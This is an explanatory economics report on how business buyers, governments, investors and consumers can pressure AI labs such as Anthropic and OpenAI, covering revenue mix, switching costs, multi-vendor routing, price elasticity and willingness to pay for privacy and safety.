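# Customer pressure on AI labs: business buyers, governments, insurers and boycotts

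## Who pays AI labs, and when does payment give leverage?

Customer pressure is an attempt to change a company's behavior by those who pay it, insure its customers or supply something it needs. AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, face several forms of it. Business buyers write security terms into contracts, government departments set rules for what they will buy, insurers refuse to cover certain losses, consumers cancel subscriptions, and artists keep their work out of training data. The aim is often safety, such as stricter testing before release or a ban on some military use. Some customers instead want a lab to drop limits they find inconvenient. In both cases, their leverage depends first on how much of the lab's money they provide and how easily the lab could replace it.

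### The payers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances in October 2026 in a Form S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Financial figures for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, come from executives' remarks and leaks.

Most of Anthropic's money comes from businesses that pay for what they use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from consumption-based pricing, which charges by model use rather than a fixed subscription. Third-quarter revenue alone was $16.96 billion, according to an amended filing cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Over the twelve months to September, more than 11,900 customers each brought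 in at least $100,000, more than 1,900 at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. The quarterly figures for those twelve months add up to roughly $35 billion, so a customer paying $10 million supplied about 0.03% of revenue.

Many of these businesses never buy from Anthropic directly. In 2025, 47% of its revenue came through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023, and the two kept about 16 cents of each dollar. These figures come from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that drew on Reuters' copy of a confidential draft of the filing. Two customers, whom Anthropic did not name, each accounted for 12% of revenue. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic that Fortune (2026) valued at about $74 billion on paper in April, supplies it with computing power, and resells Claude to its own business customers. A bank that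 buys Claude through Amazon is therefore dealing with a middleman that has its own reasons to keep selling Claude.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in October 2024 that consumers supplied about 75% of its revenue (Gulf News, *OpenAI CFO says 75 per cent of its revenue comes from paying*). Their share had fallen to 60% by the start of 2026, and in August Friar told shareholders that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, at $50 billion. This total is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts some cloud sales in full, while OpenAI counts certain ones after the cloud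 company has taken its share (City AM, *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*).

Few of ChatGPT's users pay. The usual figure is about 5% of 800 million, but it is old and second-hand, repeated by Aigazine from a 2025 Financial Times report. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says enterprise revenue has crossed 40% of total sales* (2026) reported that weekly users had reached 910 million by April 2026. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reported that OpenAI forecast 122 million consumer subscribers for 2026, largely because of an $8 tier that carries advertising. If the forecast holds and the audience stays near 910 million, about 13% would be paying. Advertisers would also be paying, for the size of the audience.

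Governments buy from AI labs, but they can also scare off other buyers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which means it found that the company's product endangers national security systems. The designation bars Anthropic from specified government work. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic said this could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

Investors have so far put more money into AI labs than anyone else. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its October filing and still had $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Its revenue since the start of 2025 is about $38 billion. The share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion more, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This money gives investors little control. Under the share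 structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. An investor who dislikes the lab's conduct can sell shares or decline to buy the next issue, but can hardly outvote the founders or the trust.

### Exit and voice

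The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how dissatisfied customers respond. They can leave (exit) or stay and demand change (voice). Exit is quick and needs no argument, but managers who see sales fall may not learn why. Customers who complain give their reasons, but complaining takes effort, and managers listen more when the customer could plausibly leave. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is the attachment that keeps customers from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work.

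Hirschman had doubts about exit. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to go, which leaves the firm with those who never complained. When every firm in a market has the same fault, each may lose unhappy customers to its rivals and gain theirs, so no firm's revenue falls and none has a reason to fix the fault. The market for AI models looks vulnerable to this, because a user who leaves one lab over a safety failing will usually move to another that trains similar models by similar methods.

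An AI lab's customers exit by cancelling subscriptions or moving work to a competitor's model. They exercise voice most formally in procurement, the process by which an organisation chooses vendors and sets the terms of purchase. A buyer can, for example, refuse to sign without an outside audit or a commitment to prompt notice of security incidents. People who are not customers can also apply pressure by withholding inputs that labs need, such as text, images, skilled labour, computing power and capital. A data strike is a coordinated refusal by creators or users to supply data that AI developers want. Its force depends on what it would cost to replace that data, not on how much the strikers spend.

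### When a lab gives way

Suppose that a group of customers demands a change and threatens to leave without it. A lab whose managers looked only at money would concede when the loss they expected from refusing was larger than the cost of conceding:

**R × m × T × (1 − s) + H + P + I > C**

- **R** is the yearly revenue that the lab expects to lose if it refuses and to keep if it concedes. A threat that managers half believe counts for half, so $10 million of business at even odds enters as $5 million.
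- **m** is the margin, the share of each lost dollar that would have been profit once the lab has saved the cost of serving the customer.
- **T** is the number of years the loss lasts.
- **s** is the share of the lost profit, between 0 and 1, that other buyers make good by taking up the capacity.
- **H** is the expected loss in hiring, from staff who leave and candidates who decline.
- **P** is the expected loss of reputation, chiefly future sales to people who had no part in the dispute.
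- **I** is the expected loss in investment, from capital that becomes dearer or harder to raise.
- **C** is the cost of conceding. It includes the work itself, any sales lost because the product does less or arrives later, and the further demands that a concession may invite.

By Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the half-year in which it took in $16.28 billion, which leaves a margin of about 85 cents on each dollar. On a sale through Amazon or Google, the cloud company's cut would reduce that to around 70 cents. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's margin on paying users, after the cost of running the models for them, was 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024.

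If a customer that spends $10 million a year with Anthropic were certain to leave for two years, the lab would stand to lose $17 million in profit at an 85% margin, or $3.4 million if other buyers replaced 80% of it. That is enough to win a contract clause or a special data setting, which costs the lab little. It is far too little to delay a release or change how the lab trains its models, because those changes affect every customer and impose costs across the whole business. The roughly 250 largest customers would have much more leverage if they all acted together, since they bring in at least $2.5 billion a year, about 7% of the twelve-month total. Either of the two customers that each supplied 12% in 2025 would also have much more leverage.

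The inequality also applies to customers who want fewer limits, and it tends to favor them. When a lab drops a safeguard, much of the resulting harm may fall on third parties, at no expense to the lab. The cost of conceding, C, then looks small to the lab even where the harm to the public is large. Staff anger can raise C, and so can managers' own convictions, which a purely financial calculation omits. Anthropic has some legal room to act on such convictions because it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh other interests besides those of shareholders.

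### Scarce computing power and free users

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic was adding $10 million of annual sales about every hour. Such growth makes a departing customer harmless only when the lab is short of computing power and cannot serve everyone who wants to buy. The capacity that the customer gives up then goes to the next in the queue, s comes close to 1, and the lab loses almost nothing. A lab with spare capacity could have had both the new sales and the old ones, so it still loses revenue when a customer leaves.

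Anthropic has been in roughly this position. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company told investors it had at times sought more capacity than cloud providers were willing to supply. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power, which by its own account cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. When a customer leaves, a lab in that situation can also give up its most expensive rented computing power first, so it saves more than the average cost of serving a customer and loses a margin of less than 85%.

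A glut of computing capacity would reverse this, so a walkout that barely hurts a lab one year could be painful two years later. Rijo put Anthropic's signed purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, and the company owes much of that whether or not anyone uses the machines. Its customers can mostly cut their usage at short notice. If machines were already idle, losing a customer would save the lab almost nothing and no other buyer would be waiting, so almost all the lost revenue would be lost profit.

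In late 2026 there were some signs that customers were gaining leverage. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts took some $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But Anthropic was still paying a premium for extra machines, so it did not have a surplus of them, and on that evidence customers' leverage was still weak.

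When someone who uses ChatGPT without paying leaves, OpenAI saves money at first, because that person uses computing power and brings in little or no direct revenue. The departure can still hurt OpenAI later, since free users are the people most likely to become subscribers, advertisers pay to reach them, and investors treat the weekly user count as a measure of growth. A mass departure of free users would therefore put pressure on OpenAI mainly through investors and future advertising sales, and it would have to be large enough to noticeably reduce a total of 910 million weekly users.

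Business usage shows up in investors' figures much faster. According to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic calculates its run-rate revenue, the headline number for its growth, by multiplying the last 28 days of consumption-based sales by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription income. A customer who spends $1 million on usage every four weeks and then stops lowers that number by $13 million within a month. Just before a share sale, managers might mind that drop more than the lost profit.

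### The buyer's own risk and external risk

Customers with leverage will ask for safety only if they want it, and businesses mostly want to protect themselves. A business bears the loss if a model leaks its clients' documents, gets a figure wrong or fails during the working day. Software agents, which carry out tasks on their own, add to these risks. Franzen noted Anthropic's warning in its filing that it remains unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organisation that deploys it. Buyers have good reason to bargain over such risks and to pay for improvements.

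External risk is harm from an AI system that falls on people outside the contract between buyer and vendor. If an insurance company uses a model to summarise claims, and a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack with a pathogen, the harm from that attack is an external risk from the company's point of view. Most of the damage would also be external if a lab lost control of a system it was still testing. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe (quoted in Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO*).

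As with pollution, most of the harm can fall on people outside the transaction. Suppose a safeguard would raise prices by $100,000 a year for each of 1,000 business customers, or $100 million in total. Each year it would prevent an expected $20 million of harm to those customers and $500 million of harm to everyone else. The safeguard would benefit society far more than it costs, but each customer would pay $100,000 to avoid $20,000 of harm to itself, so a sensible purchasing manager would refuse. A manager who cares about the public has a further reason to hold back, because the safeguard depends almost entirely on the other 999 customers paying, and it would protect everyone if they did.

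The two kinds of risk sometimes overlap. Better defences against hackers protect a customer's files and also make it harder for a criminal to steal the model, so a buyer who pays to protect its own files also gives the public some protection. Law can shift external risk onto buyers by making them liable for harm their AI does to others. A government differs from other buyers because many of the outsiders who would suffer are its own citizens, though the department that signs the contract may have other priorities.

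## How easily can customers change AI vendors?

A lab has little reason to fear dissatisfied customers who cannot leave. Whether they can leave depends on their switching costs, meaning the money, time and performance they would lose by changing vendors. Someone who chats with Claude or ChatGPT in a browser may be able to switch in an afternoon, while a bank that has built hundreds of automated processes around one model could need months.

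### What ties a customer to a vendor

A business that builds on an AI model writes prompts, or instructions for the model, and tunes them until the results are good enough. It also writes tests, often for the mistakes its current model tends to make. Researchers who moved tuned prompts between models got mixed results. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compared 11 models on a test of drawing inferences from text, a prompt tuned for one model left another 1.4% less accurate on average than its ordinary prompt did. Transfers worked better for chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), where 31 of 49 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama and GPT-4.1 too, though by less, and a few did worse than the untuned originals.

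Prompts lose little performance on average when moved to another model, but a firm cannot tell in advance which ones will fail. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened prompts usually worked on other models, but one produced with a Qwen model failed on all five of the others. A firm that uses 300 prompts daily would have to retest all of them, and this testing makes up much of the cost of changing vendors.

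Agents make switching harder because they depend on a platform as well as a model. The platform supplies the software that lets a model call other programs, keep track of a long task and hand work to another agent, and each lab's platform does this differently. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported a VentureBeat survey from August. Of the 75 companies that had OpenAI's agent tools, 52 called them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's. The samples are small, and the survey did not measure how hard it is to switch. But a company that runs Claude inside someone else's platform can replace the model and keep the rest, while one that built its agents on a lab's own platform may have to rebuild them.

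*Anthropic*, a research note by Rolfes (2026) for the financial-data firm PitchBook, describes much stronger ties between customers and vendors in programming. Customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into their compliance procedures and the automated systems that test and release their software. Rolfes thought the tool was too deeply embedded for customers to replace it, even if a rival had a better model. Rolfes, an investment analyst, made this judgement in June, before Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

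Chatbots also accumulate information about their users. Someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about a medical condition or a half-written novel would have to explain it all again elsewhere or copy it over. Most of this memory is ordinary text, so copying it is tedious but not difficult. Some business systems instead store what they learn about each user in a form that only one model can use. One such form is the soft prompt, a string of numbers that a system learns for each user to personalise a model's answers. Soft prompts stop working when the firm replaces the model, and *Don't Start Over* (2026) proposes a converter that translates them for the new one.

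Before a large company lets a new vendor handle its data, its security and legal staff usually check where the data will go, who can read it and how long the vendor will keep it. Banks and hospitals may have to satisfy a regulator as well. Because these checks delay a switch, a company may stay with an approved vendor it has come to distrust. It can avoid this by approving a second vendor before it needs one.

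Staff get used to a product, share templates for it and learn where it tends to go wrong, so they lose time when their company changes vendors. The cost per person is small, but if 5,000 employees each lose two hours to a new system and an hour of their time costs $60, the company loses $600,000.

Many large companies have also committed to spend a set amount with a cloud provider over several years in return for a discount, and AI models bought through that provider can count toward the total. Suppose a company has committed to spend $10 million with Amazon and meets $1 million of it by buying Claude there. If it switches to a vendor that does not sell through Amazon, it must spend that $1 million on other Amazon services or pay Amazon for services it doesn't use. Switching to another model on the same cloud avoids this problem. These commitments may matter a good deal to Anthropic's customers,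 since nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon and Google.

### Notice periods and minimum spends

Kahn reports that, according to Anthropic's S-1, much of the company's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and its contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with limited or no notice. A customer that pays by usage may not need to end its contract, because it can send fewer requests.

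Anthropic is trying to make it harder for customers to switch by moving businesses into non-cancelable contracts that last several years and set a minimum spend. In return, they pay less per token, the fragment of text labs use to measure usage. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) describes as a measure of revenue still to be delivered under customer arrangements. Even if all of that revenue had come in the next quarter, it would have covered less than two-thirds of the quarter's total, so Anthropic still depends heavily on customers who choose to keep buying.

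Investors would like switching to be harder. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes says that Anthropic needs to create switching costs by becoming embedded in how its customers operate. By contrast, *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the research firm Forrester, recommends that buyers resist long-term contracts and consider using several models. It also warns that Anthropic could use its new capital to buy software companies, put Claude into their products and block rival models there. Customers of those companies could then depend on Claude without having chosen it.

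A customer with a minimum-spend contract has most of its leverage before it signs and when the contract comes up for renewal. In between, the lab collects the minimum even if the customer objects to its conduct. Even a non-cancelable contract will usually let a customer leave if the vendor breaks its terms, but a safety failing only breaks the terms if they cover it. A buyer who wants the discount could ask for the right to leave without penalty if the lab drops a named safety commitment.

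The ratings below are rough estimates of how much each source of switching cost matters to three kinds of customer. The software firm in the middle column uses an application programming interface (API), which lets its programs send requests to a model.

| Source of switching cost | Chatbot subscriber | Software firm using an API | Large regulated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Low | High | High |
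| Agent tools | Low | High | High |
| Memory and chat history | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Security approval | None | Low | High |
| Staff habits | Low | Low | High |
| Cloud commitments | None | Low to medium | High |
| Minimum-spend contract | None | Depends on size | High |

A subscriber can cancel at the end of the month, and only habit and stored conversations discourage it. For a software firm, switching is mostly engineering work, which the firm can reduce by designing its product for several models from the start. A large regulated company can threaten to withdraw the most money from a lab, but it is also the slowest to switch, because better engineering doesn't shorten its approvals, retraining or contracts.

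### Using several vendors at once

Companies can pay much of the technical cost in advance through multi-vendor routing, which means sending each task to whichever of several vendors' models suits it best, usually by software. A typical system works as follows:

1. The company's program sends its request to a router, a piece of software that accepts requests in one standard format.
2. The router applies the company's rules. These might allow legal documents to go only to vendors that the security team has approved, and send hard programming to an expensive model and simple sorting to a cheap one.
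3. The router translates the request into the chosen vendor's format and forwards it.
4. If that vendor is down or too slow, the router tries the next model on the company's list.
5. The router records the cost and the result, and the company's engineers adjust the rules.

The engineers drop a vendor by changing a rule in the second step. They have to test the replacement first, but a company that already sends some work to another lab has done part of that testing.

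OpenRouter is a large public marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one connection. When several companies host the same model, OpenRouter can choose among them by price, speed or capacity, and developers can name fallback models, according to *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025). Fradkin studied two programming apps and two chat apps on OpenRouter in early 2025, and all four used a mix of models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used a much larger sample, from January 2024 to April 2026, and found that 70% of accounts used at least two providers and that the average account used more than five models. But OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the world's AI traffic, and people who sign up to a marketplace of models are more likely than most to want several.

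Payment records from Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment company, cover more ordinary businesses. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of the US businesses in Ramp's sample paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid any AI vendor at all. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 85.4%, which is 28.6 points more than the share that paid any vendor, so at least 28.6% of the businesses paid both labs. That is about half of those that paid any AI vendor.

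The half of AI buyers that pay both labs could not necessarily drop either one right away. Ramp's index counts any payment during the month, as Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026*, so one employee's subscription could be enough for a company to be counted. A company's programmers may also use Claude while its marketing staff use ChatGPT, with no plan for either product to replace the other.

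### How fast customers move

AI vendors' shares of business spending can change a lot in a year. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on APIs rose from 40% to 55%, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures call for some caution. Google's API sales may still have grown, because the whole market did. Menlo put total business spending on running AI at $177 billion, up from $33 billion a year earlier. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales more than doubled.

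In Ramp's data, which count paying businesses rather than dollars, Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed close. Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), and led by 41% to 39% in May, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). By August OpenAI was gaining ground again (Kitson, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, 2026), but Anthropic was about four points ahead in October. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, a newcomer that makes the Grok models, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a single month. Many businesses pay more than one lab, so a gain like this doesn't necessarily mean that any customers left a rival.

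Customers also change models without changing labs. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous Sonnet fell, but Fradkin saw no obvious drop in use of competing models. The new Sonnet kept its users even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and scored higher on a programming test, 72.9% against 60.4%. Fradkin could not say whether users stayed because of quality that the tests didn't measure, the brand, or close integration with programming tools, which is the only one of the three that is clearly a switching cost.

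*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, followed groups of users who started with a model in the same month. Most groups shrank fast, but about 40% of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using that model in the fifth month. The researchers suggest that these users had a task no earlier model could do, built their systems around the first one that could, and then had little reason to move. They inferred this from usage patterns, without reading anyone's prompts. The figures may overstate how many customers labs lose, because the study tracks individual models, and a user who moved to a newer Claude would count as having left.

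### When a move is worth making

Suppose that a firm spends $1 million a year with one lab and is considering another that it believes to be safer. Moving would cost $200,000, and the firm plans two years ahead. That makes $100,000 for each year, so the safer vendor must be worth at least $100,000 a year more to the firm, net of any price difference. More generally, a move pays when

**V − D > K / N**

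where V is the yearly value to the firm of the extra safety, D is the extra price it would pay each year, K is the switching cost and N is the number of years over which it expects to benefit. V will normally leave out external risk, which the firm has little financial reason to pay for. If the safer vendor charged 5% more, D would be $50,000 and the safety would have to be worth more than $150,000 a year.

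A minimum-spend contract can sharply increase how much more a safer vendor must be worth to justify switching. If the firm owed its present lab at least $600,000 for the coming year, whether or not it used the service, moving everything at once would cost $800,000, or $400,000 a year over two years. The firm would probably do better to move the $400,000 of work above the minimum now and the rest when the contract ends. If a working router cut the switching cost to $20,000, the safer vendor would need to be worth only $10,000 a year more.

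The firm also has to guess how long the new vendor will stay ahead. Rolfes put the half-life of a lead on performance tests at six to twelve months. If leads in safety are equally short, the firm might count on only six months of benefit, so a $200,000 move would need an advantage worth $400,000 a year to break even. Rapid progress can discourage a firm from moving even where contracts allow it.

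### Leaving, returning and giving a reason

Easy switching seems to both strengthen and weaken customer pressure. A lab is more likely to believe a customer's threat to leave if switching is easy, but the customer may also return sooner, which reduces the lab's loss. If a lab earns an 85% margin on a customer who spends $1 million a year, it loses $1.7 million in profit if the customer leaves for two years, but only about $140,000 if the customer returns after two months.

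Easy return mainly weakens protests in which customers leave a lab without setting a condition for coming back. Customers who return for the next good model, whatever the lab has done about safety, only give it a reason to release good models. If customers will return only once the lab has fixed the problem they left over, the lab gains by fixing it, and their offer is believable because returning is easy. Where changing vendors takes a year of work, a lab has little hope of winning customers back, so it has less reason to concede to those who have left.

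Some customers return to a vendor they left. Aubakirova and colleagues found groups of DeepSeek users that shrank and then grew again, which they attribute to people trying the alternatives and deciding that DeepSeek suited their work better or cost less. This ordinary comparison shopping puts pressure on labs over performance and price.

A lab also has to know what customers objected to, and it can rarely learn this from its sales figures. Observers had several explanations for Anthropic's slower third quarter. Mowshowitz mentions a run of Claude models that people disliked, problems with the data retention terms of its Fable model, an impressive new model from OpenAI and a possible seasonal lull. Kharazian (2026) says in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that cheaper models were also reducing AI spending. Some customers had spent too much. A consultant told Axios that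 one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. If any customers left over safety in those months, the sales total would not distinguish them from customers who left or spent less for other reasons.

Suppose a lab has 10,000 business customers and normally loses 250 to 350 a month. If another 40 leave over a safety failing, the total may well stay within the usual range, and managers will have no reason to look for a cause. Departures are even harder to notice when the remaining customers are spending more. Rolfes conservatively estimated that Anthropic's existing customers as a group were spending 40% more than a year earlier, even after accounting for those who had cut back or left.

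Routing makes it even harder for a lab to tell why a customer has moved work elsewhere. When a router shifts work to a cheaper model under a standing rule, nobody at the company may have made a decision that day, and the lab sees only that requests have fallen. A deliberate protest looks the same to the lab unless the customer explains it. The most useful explanation would state the lab's failing, how much work the customer has moved and what would bring it back. A company with a router can also move only part of its work, say 30%, so that the lab loses revenue immediately and could still lose the rest.

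A few large customers could get a lab's attention by cutting their usage more easily than thousands of small ones could. Kharazian found that, among the companies in Ramp's data, 1% supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from the group. Most of these are technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital. If ten of them cut their usage in the same week and gave the same reason, a lab's managers would be unlikely to mistake the drop for a seasonal dip.

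## Will customers pay more for a safer model?

Safety work costs money, so a lab that does more of it than its rivals must charge more or earn less. The sales it would lose by charging more depend on price elasticity, which is the percentage change in quantity bought divided by the percentage change in price.

Suppose a lab sells $100 million of model use a year and raises its prices by 10% to fund extra safety testing. At an elasticity of −1.5, customers buy 15% less. The lab sells 85% of its old volume at 110% of its old price, which brings in $93.5 million, so it loses 6.5% of its revenue before paying for any testing. At an elasticity of −0.7, volume falls by 7% and revenue rises to $102.3 million. The lab also saves the cost of serving the lost volume. If serving customers takes 15 cents of each dollar, roughly Anthropic's figure, the 10% rise increases profit as long as demand is less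 elastic than about −1.05.

A lab that could profit by raising its prices has a reason to do so whether or not it plans any safety work. Testing a model costs the same however many tokens the lab later sells, so this cost doesn't change which price is most profitable. Higher prices will therefore pay for safety only if customers value safety, or if the lab was already charging less than the most profitable price.

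### Measured elasticities

Most of the estimates come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models. Aubakirova and colleagues compared the models there and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. This almost certainly understates how much price matters, because expensive models tend to be better and their quality attracts users despite the price.

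Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided the problem by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies often host the same model at different prices. They used 32,539 daily observations of hosts and controlled for each model's popularity that day and each host's usual share of the model's traffic. They estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, compared with −0.55 when they ignored differences between models. Some of this response to price came from OpenRouter's routing software rather than customers.

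In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis, Lisk (2026) grouped models by company and by tier, such as flagship or value, and estimated an elasticity of −0.78. Lisk had to assume how much AI use took place outside OpenRouter, and assuming a smaller amount changed the estimate to −1.10. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed individual model versions over 138 weeks and estimated about −0.7 for a typical one. They noted that this is hard to reconcile with labs' behavior, because a lab facing an elasticity weaker than −1 would gain by charging more. When they worked backwards from labs' margins and from prices across models, they got figures as strong as −2. The plausible range therefore includes values at which a lab would gain from a 10% price rise and values at which it would not. None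 of these researchers could vary prices at random to settle the question.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discounted two of its three new GPT-5.6 models. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that between July 27 and August 14, daily use of the mid-range model, Terra, rose 5.6 times and use of the cheapest, Luna, rose 13.8 times. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose only 1.1 times. Most of the share that the discounted models gained came from other labs. Some of the growth in Terra and Luna would have happened without the discounts because the models were new, but Sol was also new and grew much less.

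Customers are insensitive to a model's price when they see no close substitute for it. A firm that spends $5 on a model to save an hour of a programmer's time will hardly notice a 10% price increase. But if the same firm considers two models equally good, it may well switch to the cheaper one to save 10%.

Buyers do not treat models with the same test scores as interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same scores, yet handled only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. The researchers suggested that the scores miss some differences in ability, or that buyers care about brand, privacy and customer support. Lisk estimated that a price change at one closed model moved about 15 times as much demand to other closed models as to open-weight ones. A closed lab that charged extra for safety would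 lose customers mainly to the other big closed labs. If a law imposed the same cost on all of them, each would lose less business, because customers would have fewer good alternatives at the old price.

### The backlash over AI bills

Businesses became more careful about AI spending in 2026. Axios reported that in June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". It also cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Forrester noted that some organisations had already pulled back because of usage charges.

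Many customers looked for cheaper models, and prices varied widely. Some 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and about 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), citing Fortune. The article also reported a test by the programming-tool company Cursor, which compared the cost of different ways to build a web browser from scratch. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for everything cost a little over $10,000. Using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 only for the work that justified its price, and Cursor's own model for the rest, cost $1,339.

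Ruwitch (2026) described the same shift among startups in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that customers' savings from switching could slow growth at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The labs responded mostly by cutting the prices of their cheaper models. In July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% but left Sol's unchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, attributed the cuts to efficiency gains. After the cut, a million tokens of Luna's output cost $1.20. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 each cost 50 cents for the same amount, Willison found. Business speakers at a September conference said these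 cheaper releases and open-weight models were helping them control costs, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*.

At the top of the market, by contrast, Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on December 1. A safety surcharge would also be easier to collect there. Adding 10% to Fable would raise the price of those 750,000 words from $50 to $55, which hardly changes the comparison with DeepSeek at 87 cents. A customer who already pays 57 times as much has presumably decided that DeepSeek isn't good enough. The extra $5 would matter more in a comparison with OpenAI's best model. For routine jobs such as sorting emails, many models are good enough, so customers could easily leave a vendor that charged extra for safety.

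Even customers who never leave a big lab can use cheap open-weight models to bargain for lower prices. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that these models can hold down what the big labs charge without winning much of the market. A careful lab's surcharge may also leave the public slightly less protected with each customer it drives to an open-weight model, because whoever runs such a model can usually remove its safeguards.

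### What users say and what they pay for

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Six times, each user chose between two hypothetical subscription plans or refused both. The plans varied at random in price, whether people at the company read conversations, whether the company trained models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou used the choices to calculate the price increase that would cancel out the appeal of each feature.

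| Feature of the plan | Value to users per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. Yet price was the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%.

These sums are large next to a $20 subscription, and users' behavior doesn't match them. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more, but 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT.

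An earlier survey, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), found that respondents were on average unwilling to trade their chatbot history for a subscription worth $200 a month. But about 60% of users in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, so many may be giving that history away for free.

Answers like these overstate willingness to pay, mainly because someone who picks the private plan in a survey doesn't have to pay the $11.20. They may also enjoy feeling like a careful person. The survey describes the feature plainly and gives them no reason to doubt that the company will keep its promise, whereas in a real purchase they would have to find the privacy terms, understand them and believe them. Zou's calculation also left out the cases in which people refused both plans, so the dollar values describe users who were willing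 to choose one.

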